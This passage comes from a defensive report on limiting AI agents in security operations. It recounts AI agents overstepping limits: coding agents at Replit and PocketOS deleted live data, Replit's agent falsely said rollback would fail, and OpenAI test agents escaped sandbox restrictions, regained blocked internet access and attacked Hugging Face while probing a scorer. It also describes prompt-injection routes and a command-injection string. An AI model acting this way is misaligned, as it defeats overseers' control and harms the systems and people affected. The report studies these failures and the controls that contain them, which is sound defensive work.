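| Hostile telemetry | A way to get text into a log | The model reads the text while investigating and makes a bad request |
| Poisoned tool description | Control of an MCP server or its updates | The model reads the description before it starts work and makes a bad request |
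| Stolen credentials | The agent's password or access token | The attacker sends requests to the executor directly |

A tool description can do more damage than a log line because the model reads it in every run. The description of a harmless log search, for instance, could include text that encourages the model to isolate machines. Cleaning the telemetry would not remove that text. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording a hash of each tool's schema when it enters the model's context. Software can then compare the hash with that of the approved version and stop if they differ. This detects a definition that changes after approval, but not one that was already malicious when approved.

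An attacker with the agent's credentials doesn't have to deceive the model, so filters and training don't prevent this attack. The SOC can limit the damage by giving the agent credentials that expire quickly and work only from its own machine. It can also look for requests that don't match any recorded step in the model's investigations, since these may come from an attacker.

### The Binance theft

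In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with the help of one of the company's own AI tools. Binance's first statement, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, focused on an engineer's compromised laptop. A fuller account four days later mentioned the AI tool, and Greig (2026) summarises that account in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*.

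The campaign began in June, when an engineer downloaded malware while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance detected it and replaced the machine, but the hackers had already learned about the development team. In September another engineer, who was interviewing for a fake job, downloaded an assignment containing malicious code, which the company's endpoint security software did not detect. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's machine to take over two more, and by 29 October they had reached the systems that authorise cryptocurrency transfers. US agencies blame North Korea, which denies involvement.

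Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says the novelty is "not that the attacker had AI. It is that the victim did". The hackers used the tool on 20 October to help reach the two additional machines. The other steps were familiar and did not require a language model: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

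Segal seems to be right about the novelty, though Greig also notes that the tactics resemble dozens of earlier North Korean attacks. The tool was not necessarily the main cause of the theft, because the hackers already controlled an engineer's laptop and might have reached the other two machines without AI. Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling" but has not explained how the hackers used it. They could have altered the software, given it orders through the engineer's account, or fed it misleading text. The case is therefore evidence that attackers will use a company's AI tools against it, but it doesn't show that these hackers used prompt injection.

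Binance said it lost time because it had to work out how to revoke access and authorisations while the theft was under way. A SOC agent that can isolate machines across a company could cause widespread disruption during a similar delay, so staff need a tested way to revoke its access before they give it that power.

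## What has happened when automated systems took unintended actions?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented public case of a language-model agent in a SOC isolating the wrong machine, ending the wrong process or disabling the wrong account. Such mistakes probably happen, since even Microsoft's precision figure for Defender's automatic isolation allows for some errors, but companies rarely publish them.

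*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI systems, most of them agents. In 92 of these, the system failed without an attacker triggering it, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. Another 285 are weaknesses that researchers or companies reported or demonstrated, only five of which caused real harm. The mix of events therefore depends heavily on who chooses to publish. Kumar and colleagues warn that the catalogue can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it doesn't count agents that ran without trouble or failures that nobody disclosed.

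In one of their comparisons, which covers events where a generative AI agent acted, 54% of the events involving fully autonomous systems caused real harm, compared with 8% of those involving systems that needed approval. This is not strong evidence for approval gates, because most of the difference could come from how the events became public. The approval group contains only one attack seen in real use and one failure without an attacker, while the autonomous group contains 33 such events.

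SOC cases are lacking partly because few agents have had the power to cause one. In Sacra's *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*, the unnamed security chief of a large company says that agents are starting with Tier 1 alerts while people keep making the critical decisions. Even Defender's automatic isolation was still a preview feature in Microsoft's documentation in mid-2026.

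Companies also have reasons to keep these incidents quiet. Customers who can't make payments for forty minutes see an ordinary outage, and breach laws mostly concern stolen data. Publishing the details of an incident could embarrass the company and its vendor, and could show attackers how to trigger an isolation. Some companies may not know that an agent was responsible, since only about half of the respondents in Illumio's survey said they could audit every action an agent took.

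### Faulty updates to security software

Security software caused large outages long before it included language models. On 21 April 2010, McAfee sent customers a routine update to the patterns its antivirus software used to recognise malware. One pattern matched `svchost.exe`, a genuine Windows file that runs many of the system's background services. The software had permission to quarantine anything that matched, so it removed the file from computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. Thousands of computers, including some in hospitals and universities, lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly.

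McAfee had not tested the update with its current antivirus program on that version of Windows. The company withdrew the update within hours and issued a repair. Restoring a quarantined file is normally easy, but without this file many of the affected computers could not download the repair, so staff had to fix them one at a time.

CrowdStrike's outage of July 2024 also involved fixed rules rather than an AI agent. Its endpoint sensor receives frequent updates that tell it what suspicious behaviour to look for. The company's own analysis traced the failure to a mismatch between two parts of the system:

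1. The definition for a new kind of detection rule listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The first rules of this kind accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read it and the tests passed.
3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that did need the last value. The validator assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 and approved the rule.
4. The sensor tried to read a value that wasn't there. It runs in the core of Windows, so Windows crashed too.

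An `isolate_host` schema could have the same fault if its designer added a field that the executor's code did not yet handle.

The sensor also did not check how many values it had before reading one, and CrowdStrike sent this type of update to all its customers without trying it on a small group first. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to start many machines in a special mode and delete the file, sometimes after finding an encryption key. It took about ten days to bring 99% of the sensors back online.

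An agent that handles one alert at a time would normally spread a mistake more slowly. But many companies use the same few models, so a change to one model could cause the same mistake simultaneously at every company that uses it.

The outages of November 2026 are a less certain case. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked failures at several US banks and in an internal NSA communications system to botched patches for security flaws that AI had found. It is still unclear whether an AI tool recommended bad fixes or people installed good ones carelessly.

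Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". If that is right, human approval did little to prevent the outages. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance sees the disruption as a necessary phase, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs. He says staff can't fully test every patch because there are so many and attackers exploit known flaws quickly.

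### Coding agents with access to live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent could write code and run commands on the application's live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing. It still ran a command that deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,100 companies.

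The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. Lemkin tried it anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might not have recovered the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged in a post that an "agent in development deleted data from the production database". The post is cited by *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a paper that reproduces real incidents. Replit had not separated the database used for development from the one holding live data, a safeguard it started to add after the incident. A code freeze was in place, but only as an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the database enforced it.

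A similar failure hit the software company PocketOS in April 2026. Its coding agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential problem. According to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, but it destroyed production systems. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the database was gone in nine seconds.

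The agent's first mistake was using a token that nobody had given it for this task. A token limited to staging could have stopped the deletion, as could a rule that a person must confirm any deletion in production. In IT Security Guru (2026), Darren Guccione argues that the agent "has effectively been granted privileged access regardless of what it was told". Guccione runs Keeper Security, which sells access controls, but his argument is sound. Suppose a company tells its SOC agent to investigate only office laptops, and the agent finds an EDR token in an old script. If the token works for every machine, the agent can isolate the payments server.

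When Crane, who runs PocketOS, asked what had happened, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote "I didn't verify". Replit's agent also apologized. These confessions got a good deal of news coverage, but they are poor evidence of why the agents acted as they did, and the agents' commands and permissions are better evidence. A model writes such an explanation after the event, often in response to an angry question, and Replit's agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

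### OpenAI's test agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI went far beyond their authority and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, rather than using them for defense, and had turned off some of the safeguards that protect its customers. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was allowed to attack a particular piece of software and install software packages. It was not allowed to use the internet or contact agents working on other tasks.

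According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first sign of trouble came on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents. By July a much larger group of agents was communicating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

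OpenAI (2026) initially said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the automatic scorer. Many could already produce the answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. METR had to rely heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warns that those tools are often unreliable.

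Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. A SOC agent could face a similar problem if it were told to remove an intruder from a server that had never had one.

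Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their permissions. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning but still saw it as a way to reach its goal. Another paused because it had no permission to harm real systems, but carried on after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part. A SOC agent could likewise mistake a chat message for authorisation, so the executor has to verify approval itself rather than rely on the agent's belief that it has it.

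OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. An internal team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI blocked one route and rebuilt the affected service, but by 8 July the agents had regained internet access and were communicating again. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

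The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data and credentials. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, the day after a security alert.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the original weakness, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It found no sign that the attacker had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI deactivated its research model and restricted access to it. It also paused some training while it strengthened its security.

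A language model that sorted security alerts helped Hugging Face detect the break-in, and other models analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. The leading commercial models had refused to do this analysis because the logs contained real attack commands, much as GPT-5 refused some of the SIABench exercises, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines. A SOC that depends on a commercial model should find out before an emergency whether the model will analyse such logs.

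Agents in normal use would be less likely to behave like this. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. But there have been other incidents like the one in July. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems, one of which went undetected for months. Meta reported that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test.

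### Tane and Hochstein on agents as first responders

Two engineers disagreed in August 2026 about whether agents should be the first to respond when software fails. At most software companies, engineers take turns being on call, so an alert can wake them at night. Boris Tane, who thinks agents should respond first, argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026) that companies designed this system around a shortage of human attention. He says they set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, and so miss small problems that later become serious.

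An agent could check far more signals without getting tired. In Tane's design, it dismisses false alarms, investigates the rest and fixes what it can. It calls a person only when it is stuck, and hands over the evidence it has gathered. Engineers then spend their time judging proposed repairs instead of searching through logs. Tane expects most companies to resist because they don't trust agents enough, just as they recently distrusted agents that wrote code. He is building a company based on this idea.

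Hochstein replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He agrees that agents will probably fix many problems, but he worries about unusual incidents that an agent cannot handle and tries to repair anyway. In his scenario, the repair makes things worse, the agent tries again, and people join only after several failed attempts. They then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has changed, perhaps while it is still making changes.

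Hochstein argues that an automatic controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, but that this complexity makes it harder for people to understand when it fails. He cites the crashes of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX as failures that complex control systems contributed to. He thinks language models add a further difficulty because they can pursue a goal in ways that no human colleague would, and he gives OpenAI's test agents as an example.

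In a SOC, an incident of this kind might go as follows:

1. The agent mistakes the new backup tool for an intruder and isolates the payments server.
2. The shop switches to a standby server. The sudden rush of connections there raises another alert.
3. The agent concludes that the intruder has spread, and isolates the standby server as well. The shop can no longer take payments.
4. An analyst wakes up and releases both servers. The backup tool is still running on the first one, so the original alert returns and the agent isolates that server again.

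Each of these decisions looks reasonable if the earlier ones were right. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about repeated repairs by language-model agents, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation by building on it.

No public incident yet fully matches Hochstein's forecast, but parts of it have happened separately. While trying to fix a minor credential problem, PocketOS's agent caused a major loss. OpenAI's staff blocked their test agents' internet access, and the agents got it back within days. However, those agents were trying to pass a test, not to repair a fault, and nobody had asked them to keep a service running.

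Tane and Hochstein mainly disagree about whether an agent will recognise when it can't handle a task. Tane's design depends on the agent recognising this, because the agent decides when to call a person. The evidence supports Hochstein: OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and GPT-5 seldom gave up in SIABench even when it was wrong.

Tane and Hochstein disagree less than they seem to, because Tane wants many repairs to arrive as proposed code changes that an engineer accepts or rejects. An agent that can only propose changes can't counteract what the staff are doing. Hochstein's warning applies most strongly to the other kind of repair in Tane's design, an automatic one that the agent triggers. Isolating a server is usually of this kind, because the order takes effect within seconds.

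Tane suggests starting with a two-week trial in which an agent with read-only access investigates the company's noisiest alert, and engineers count how often they reach a conclusion that the agent missed. This would test the agent's investigations safely and without much effort. But engineers would learn little about the incident that Hochstein fears, because a noisy alert is usually a familiar one and a read-only agent can't make an outage worse.

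## Which limits outside the model contain a wrong action?

Replit's coding agent could delete live data during a code freeze because the freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. Many security rules for agents have the same weakness. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents and found that 84–96% of the security rules in them had no matching built-in control (cited in Shah and Kathrotia). A model may follow such a rule most of the time, but when it doesn't, no built-in control blocks the tool call.

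A limit outside the model applies whatever the model writes. The table lists eight, in the order in which a tool call usually meets them:

| Limit | An error it stops | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | An agent that sorts email alerts tries to isolate a server | An agent with the right to isolate servers picks the wrong one |
| Closed action list | The model writes a command that wipes a disk | The model blocks an address when it should disable an account |
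| Argument checks | The request names a machine unrelated to the alert | The machine is right, but the strange program is a backup tool |
| Protected-asset rules | The agent tries to isolate the payments server by itself | The agent isolates an unlisted machine that the payments server relies on |
| Limits on rate and targets | A fault makes the agent isolate every laptop | The agent isolates one wrong laptop |
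| Preview | A request for one host would disconnect twenty virtual machines | The situation changes between the preview and the action |
| Staged execution | A bad firewall rule reaches all ten web servers | The rule breaks the first server |
| Expiry and rollback | A harmless laptop stays offline all weekend | The work its owner lost before the release |

### Narrow credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea at five levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which values the agent may pass to it, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent can give another agent.

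Agents often fail to choose the narrower tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, and any of the six could do the job. Six models used a high-privilege tool needlessly in more than 30% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Agents overreached more often when tools failed. Yang and colleagues made the low-privilege tools return temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but it switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates of overreach. Even Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which never overreached in business tasks, did so in 7.1% of infrastructure tasks.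 Instructions in the prompt helped only a little once tools began to fail. A SOC agent whose request for selective isolation times out might move on to full isolation if its credentials allow both.

A SOC can enforce the choice with a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. The proxy in *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) hides tools the agent has no right to use, and checks the agent's rights again when a call arrives. It cut unauthorised calls to zero with all three models tested, and should do the same with any other, since the check doesn't depend on the model. It would not help if an attacker stole the key that signs the agents' credentials, or if an agent passed its task to a second agent with broader rights.

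Least privilege is hard to apply to containment because the action itself requires powerful permissions. Amazon Web Services publishes a runbook (a fixed playbook) that isolates a cloud server. It warns that the runbook needs elevated privileges, such as the right to change firewall groups, and that these could lead to privilege escalation. The executor should therefore hold these privileges and offer the agent one narrow tool.

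### Choosing from a closed list

Koutidis and colleagues built an agent with a closed action list. Its model reads an incident and chooses from six "intents": block an address, end a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a custom script from a template. Host isolation isn't on the list, so the agent could not take the payments server off the network, though it could end the payment software's process.

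The model supplies the intent and its argument, and ordinary software called the manager does the rest:

1. The manager confirms that the intent is on the list.
2. It checks the argument against a strict pattern for its type, such as the format of a network address.
3. It selects a fixed template for the machine's operating system and inserts the argument. To block an address, it uses the local firewall command on Linux and the equivalent on Windows.
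4. It checks that the finished command uses only permitted programs and contains no characters that could start a second command.
5. The endpoint sensor runs the command.

Suppose an attacker gets the model to give the address as `203.0.113.50; shutdown now`. If the model wrote whole commands, the semicolon could start a second command that turned the server off. In this design, the pattern for an address doesn't allow a semicolon, so the manager rejects the request. Filenames need a looser pattern, so the scan in step 4 matters more for them.

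The model still chooses the intent and the argument, and Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can try to influence both.

### Checking who may do what to which machine

A pattern in a tool schema can check that a value is a network address, but not that the agent is allowed to block it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three agent toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised before running it. In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a request to send the shop's income to an attacker's account, because the tool existed and the account number had the right format.

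Mellafe Zuvic's alternative, ScopeGate, checks every call against lists written by staff and refuses anything the lists don't permit. It also refuses the call if the check fails with an error. The final version stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. An early version rejected any payment above a ceiling but let through the value NaN ("not a number"), because NaN is never greater than anything. The corrected check accepts only finite numbers between zero and the ceiling. A limit on how long a server may stay isolated should also accept only finite numbers between zero and a set maximum.

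Strict checks can also refuse good requests, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped. ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless requests in one test. Ten requests are too few to show much, since a gate that refused a quarter of good requests would still allow all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

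*ToolFence* (2026) adds a check on where a value came from. Its rules can require a sensitive argument to match a specified field in a specified tool's result, while the agent chooses harmless arguments freely. For `isolate_host`, the executor could require the machine's ID to match the one the endpoint sensor attached to the alert.

The two designs differ over who may write the rules. In *ToolFence*, a separate model writes them for each task after seeing only the user's request and the tool schemas, never the untrusted data. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy may come from a model, even indirectly. This seems safer for a SOC, because *ToolFence* relies on a trusted user's request, while a SOC agent usually starts work because of an alert, and attackers can write part of an alert. However, staff then have to write the rules and keep them up to date.

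### Protected assets

A company may want to exempt certain machines and accounts from automatic containment, however strong the evidence looks. Wazuh's *Additional information*, part of the manual for an open-source security platform, explains how to list addresses that an automatic response must never block. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes similar lists in Defender for accounts, groups of machines and addresses.

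An exclusion list may cover only some of the ways an action can be triggered. According to a 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*, the exclusions did not apply to responses triggered by a customer's own detection rules. One of those rules could still disable an account that was excluded from Defender's automatic disruption. An AI agent adds another way to trigger actions, so the executor has to apply the list to every tool the agent can call.

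The list also has to include whatever the protected machines rely on. If the payments server is a virtual machine, isolating the Hyper-V computer it runs on also takes the shop offline. The list has to be current, too. Bilal and colleagues point out that even a sound gate guarantees only the properties it models and can fail if its evidence is stale. If the inventory still describes the payments server as a test machine, the executor will treat it as one.

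Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection against serious attacks. An intruder would benefit from finding an excluded server. Exclusions can also switch off more than a customer intends. Setting a group of machines to "No automated response" stops automatic investigation as well as containment. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), a program that staff allow to stay connected when they isolate a machine by hand will also stay connected when Defender isolates it automatically.

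A better rule for the payments server may be to let the agent block only the unfamiliar address that the strange program contacted, leaving the server connected to the bank. An intruder could switch to another address, but the SOC would gain some time without stopping the shop's payments.

trackr.live recommends that the business, rather than the SOC alone, decide which machines to exclude. That seems right, because analysts may not know what an hour offline would cost each department.

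### How many, how fast

Most of the limits so far apply to one request at a time. An agent could isolate every laptop in the company without violating these limits, since each request is acceptable by itself.

Koutidis and colleagues' system caps the number of actions in each processing cycle and imposes a cooldown before the same detection rule can trigger action against the same target again. Limiting which machines an action affects also matters. Wazuh lets an administrator run a response on the machine that raised the alert, on one chosen machine, or on all of them. Its *How to configure active response* advises caution with the last option, which an agent's tool could omit.

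Suppose an agent may isolate at most *r* machines in any hour, and each isolation ends after *d* whole hours. The number offline at once can't exceed:

*machines offline at once* ≤ *r* × *d*

With three isolations an hour, a faulty agent can keep three machines offline if isolations expire after one hour, or twelve if they expire after four. This assumes that each order takes effect promptly. If the agent orders isolations overnight for laptops that are switched off, Defender will keep trying, and the laptops could all go offline when their owners arrive at nine. The executor should count waiting orders too, and cancel those no longer needed.

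A cap can stop an agent from containing a fast attack. Ransomware might reach 50 laptops in an hour, and an agent capped at three would leave 47 exposed. An attacker could also set off a few obvious alerts to use up the cap before starting the real attack. So when an agent reaches its cap, the executor should alert a person immediately rather than silently drop the request.

In the previous section's scenario, an analyst releases the payments server and the agent isolates it again. Cooldowns would help with these repeated isolations. But a cooldown for each pair of rule and target, as in Koutidis and colleagues' system, would not have protected the standby server, because it was a different target with a different alert. To protect the standby, the executor would need a limit on the whole payment service, such as never isolating both of its servers.

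Limits on the agent's own effort also matter. Bilal and colleagues propose budgets for tool calls, text, time and risk. When a budget runs out, the agent stops and hands the case over. They note that a run is certain to end only if the counters tracking these budgets never go down and every cycle either advances a counter or triggers a stopping rule. Otherwise, an agent could repeat an empty plan forever.

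### Preview and staged execution

A preview shows what an action would do without doing it. AWS has a runbook for containing a cloud account, and its optional `DryRun` setting reports what would happen while leaving the account unchanged. For host isolation, a useful preview would list the services and virtual machines that would lose their connection. It would catch the Hyper-V mistake if the inventory records which virtual machines run on which computer. The executor should repeat the lookup just before acting, because someone may have moved the payments server since the preview.

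Staging an action lets staff or software stop it after only a small part has gone wrong. An agent that wants to block an address on ten web servers can start with one, wait two minutes, and continue only if customers can still reach the shop. Microsoft says it first runs new detectors for Defender's automatic disruption in an audit mode, then releases them gradually if they meet its quality requirements. CrowdStrike did not stage its faulty update in July 2024 and sent it to every customer at once.

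Another form of staging holds an action in a buffer until software has checked it. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which this reduced irreversible mistakes. The delay does little harm when the action is deleting a file, but more when the action would stop an intruder who is copying card numbers.

An action with several steps needs to leave the system safe after each one. The AWS runbook for isolating a server first saves the server's firewall settings. It then creates a temporary group of settings that allows all access and a final group that isolates the server, and moves the server across gradually. If a similar process stopped halfway, it could leave a compromised server more exposed than before, so the executor needs to detect an unfinished run and complete or reverse it.

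### Expiry and rollback

Automatic expiry limits the harm from errors that nobody notices. In one of Wazuh's examples, a response reverses itself after 600 seconds. Defender's automatic isolation also expires, but its ordinary isolation lasts until someone explicitly releases the machine, according to the security vendor Attic Security. An executor that relies on ordinary isolation has to run its own timer, and if it crashes before the timer ends, an isolated laptop could stay offline.

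Expiry is dangerous when the agent was right to isolate the laptop, because an intruder's program may still be running after an hour and will regain network access when the laptop is released. The executor should warn an analyst before the isolation expires so that they can extend it.

Rollback requires a record of the earlier state. The AWS runbook backs up the firewall settings, so staff can restore them even if they differed from the standard ones. But if an engineer changes the firewall settings while the server is isolated, restoring the backup could erase those changes.

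The agent may also need a rollback. Suppose an analyst finds that the program on the payments server was harmless and releases the server, but the agent has already saved a note that the server is compromised. The agent may then isolate the server again at the next alert. Shah and Kathrotia argue that a complete rollback must also cover the agent's history, its memory, and intermediate calculations kept by the computer that runs the model. In one study they cite, leftover calculations from a cancelled step changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the cancelled text was no longer in the prompt.

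### Koutidis and colleagues' tests

Koutidis and colleagues tested their system's closed action list and its filter, which screens what the model reads and writes. Both tests used a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model on a single computer.

For the filter, they hid 200 hostile prompts in text that looked like logs and added 1,000 harmless log lines:

| | Model alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
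| Hostile inputs caught | 50 of 200 (25.0%) | 189 of 200 (94.5%) |
| Harmless lines blocked | 0 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Median delay | 0.31 seconds | 14.14 seconds |

The delay rose because each harmless input needs three model calls in a row, to check the input, do the work and check the output. Putting a smaller model in front to clear the easy cases cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds, but the share of hostile inputs caught fell to 58.0%. A fourteen-second delay is tolerable when a person will review the action anyway, but too long for tasks such as checking a login.

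All the hostile prompts came from three general jailbreak collections, so the 94.5% result is weak evidence of how the filter would handle attacks designed for a SOC, such as a believable false diagnosis. The filter could also help an attacker. The main model never sees a blocked input, so an intruder might add an obvious injection to a log line to keep the agent from reading the rest of it. For this reason, blocked inputs should go to an analyst.

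The live test simulated three attacks on a real installation of the system. The 54 alerts led to 41 proposed actions:

| Simulated attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords for remote login | 26 | 36 address blocks | None |
| Opening a remote command line for the attacker | 14 | 1 process termination | The target came from the wrong field of the alert |
| Misusing a valid account | 14 | 4 address blocks | The researchers expected the agent to disable the account |

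All 41 proposed actions required a person's approval, and none was dispatched. Each was proposed 19 to 58 seconds after the alert. The 36 blocks proposed during the password-guessing attack were correct, including one that followed an alert containing an injected instruction, which didn't mislead the model. The other five proposals, 12% of the total, were all wrong.

Koutidis and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion when they write that their control plane contained both kinds of error. They say the manager would have rejected the termination request because its target did not fit the required format, and that the closed list kept the four address blocks within a "safe whitelisted set". But the system was in manual-only mode, so it would have held back every action even without the list and the format checks.

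The format check would have caught the bad termination request only because the value in the wrong field didn't look like a process number. Alerts often include other whole numbers, such as a severity level or the ID of a detection rule. If the model had copied one of those, the request could have passed the check, and the endpoint sensor might have ended an unrelated program.

The four address blocks had the right format and were on the list, so nothing described in the paper would clearly have stopped them in automatic mode. Blocking the attacker's address has some value, but the attacker could sign in to the same account from another address. If the attack had come through an address that employees share, the block would have locked out those employees too.

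An action on the list isn't necessarily safe either. The list includes deleting files, and an agent that deleted the payment software's database could do more damage than one that isolated the server. A SOC could remove deletion from the list and lose little, because quarantine does much the same job and is easier to undo.

The design prevents the model from writing its own commands, which is a substantial benefit. But every alert in the live test came from a simulated attack, so the agent never had to handle a harmless program that looked like an intruder, such as a backup tool.

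### A policy for the laptop and the payments server

The policy below combines several of these limits for one tool. The executor runs it on every request, and the agent can't change it.

```text
decide(call, alert):
  if call.tool is not "isolate_host":            DENY
  if call does not match the schema:             DENY
  host = current inventory record for call.host_id
  if host is missing:                            DENY
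  if host.id is not alert.sensor_host_id:        DENY
  if staff released host in the last 2 hours:    ASK A PERSON
  if 3 or more isolations in the last hour:      ASK A PERSON
  if host.role is "card payments":               PREVIEW, ASK A PERSON
  if host.role is "office laptop"
     and 5 <= call.duration_minutes <= 60:       ALLOW, then release on time
  otherwise:                                     DENY

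if any check fails with an error:                DENY
```

`alert.sensor_host_id` is the ID of the machine whose endpoint sensor raised the alert. The security system fills it in, so neither the model nor an outsider typing a username can alter it.

Suppose the office laptop raises the alert. In the correct request, the agent asks to isolate the laptop for 60 minutes. In the mistaken one, it notices that the laptop recently connected to the payments server and copies that server's ID instead:

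| Check | Correct request | Mistaken request |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is on the list | Pass | Pass |
| Request matches the schema | Pass | Pass |
| Machine is in the inventory | Pass | Pass |
| Machine raised this alert | Pass | Fail: DENY |
| No recent release by staff | Pass | Not reached |
| Fewer than three isolations in the last hour | Pass | Not reached |
| Role and duration | Office laptop, 60 minutes: ALLOW | Not reached |

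The executor isolates the laptop and sets a timer to release it. The payments server stays online, and the agent receives an error stating that the server did not raise the alert.

This strictness can delay containment. If an intruder really had moved from the laptop to the payments server, the executor would still refuse the second request until the server raised its own alert or a person stepped in. The policy also can't determine whether the program on the laptop is malicious, so the executor will isolate the laptop even if the program is a backup tool, and the laptop's owner will lose up to an hour. When the payments server raises the alert, a person sees the preview and decides.

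Two agents that make requests at the same moment could exceed an hourly limit of three isolations. Both could read a count of two and go ahead, which would make four. To prevent this, the executor should reserve a place in the count before it sends the isolation order.

### Industrial systems

Factories, power stations and water plants use computers to control physical equipment. Koutidis and colleagues warn that a wrong action there could disconnect a sensor, trip a relay or stop a controller. Isolating an office laptop interrupts someone's work, but a chemical reaction continues when its controller loses the temperature reading, and reconnecting the controller ten minutes later doesn't undo any overheating.

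Industrial sites need a shorter list of permitted actions than office networks, and the list may have to depend on what the equipment is doing. A plant might let an agent cut the link to the office network but never let it act on a controller. According to Koutidis and colleagues, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology limits automatic containment in industrial control systems to actions that operators have vetted. These sites also have fewer alerts than office networks, so people can examine each one more closely, and automation saves less time.

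Letting network isolation expire automatically reduces the harm from isolating a laptop by mistake, but it could be hazardous in an industrial plant. A controller that reconnects in the middle of a process may start acting on old instructions, so an operator should choose when to restore the connection.

Many industrial devices also have no endpoint sensor. According to trackr.live, Defender's automatic isolation does not work on them, but its "contain" action can make nearby protected machines block them. If the operator's workstation is one of the machines blocking a device, the operator could be unable to monitor that device during an attack.

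Koutidis and colleagues think their closed list would suit industrial sites, but tested it only on ordinary computers and web traffic. They leave tests with real industrial equipment to future work.

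## When should an agent act without waiting for a person?

In the previous section's example policy, the agent isolates an office laptop immediately but asks a person before isolating the payments server. The right choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm a delay or a wrong isolation would cause.

### How fast attackers move

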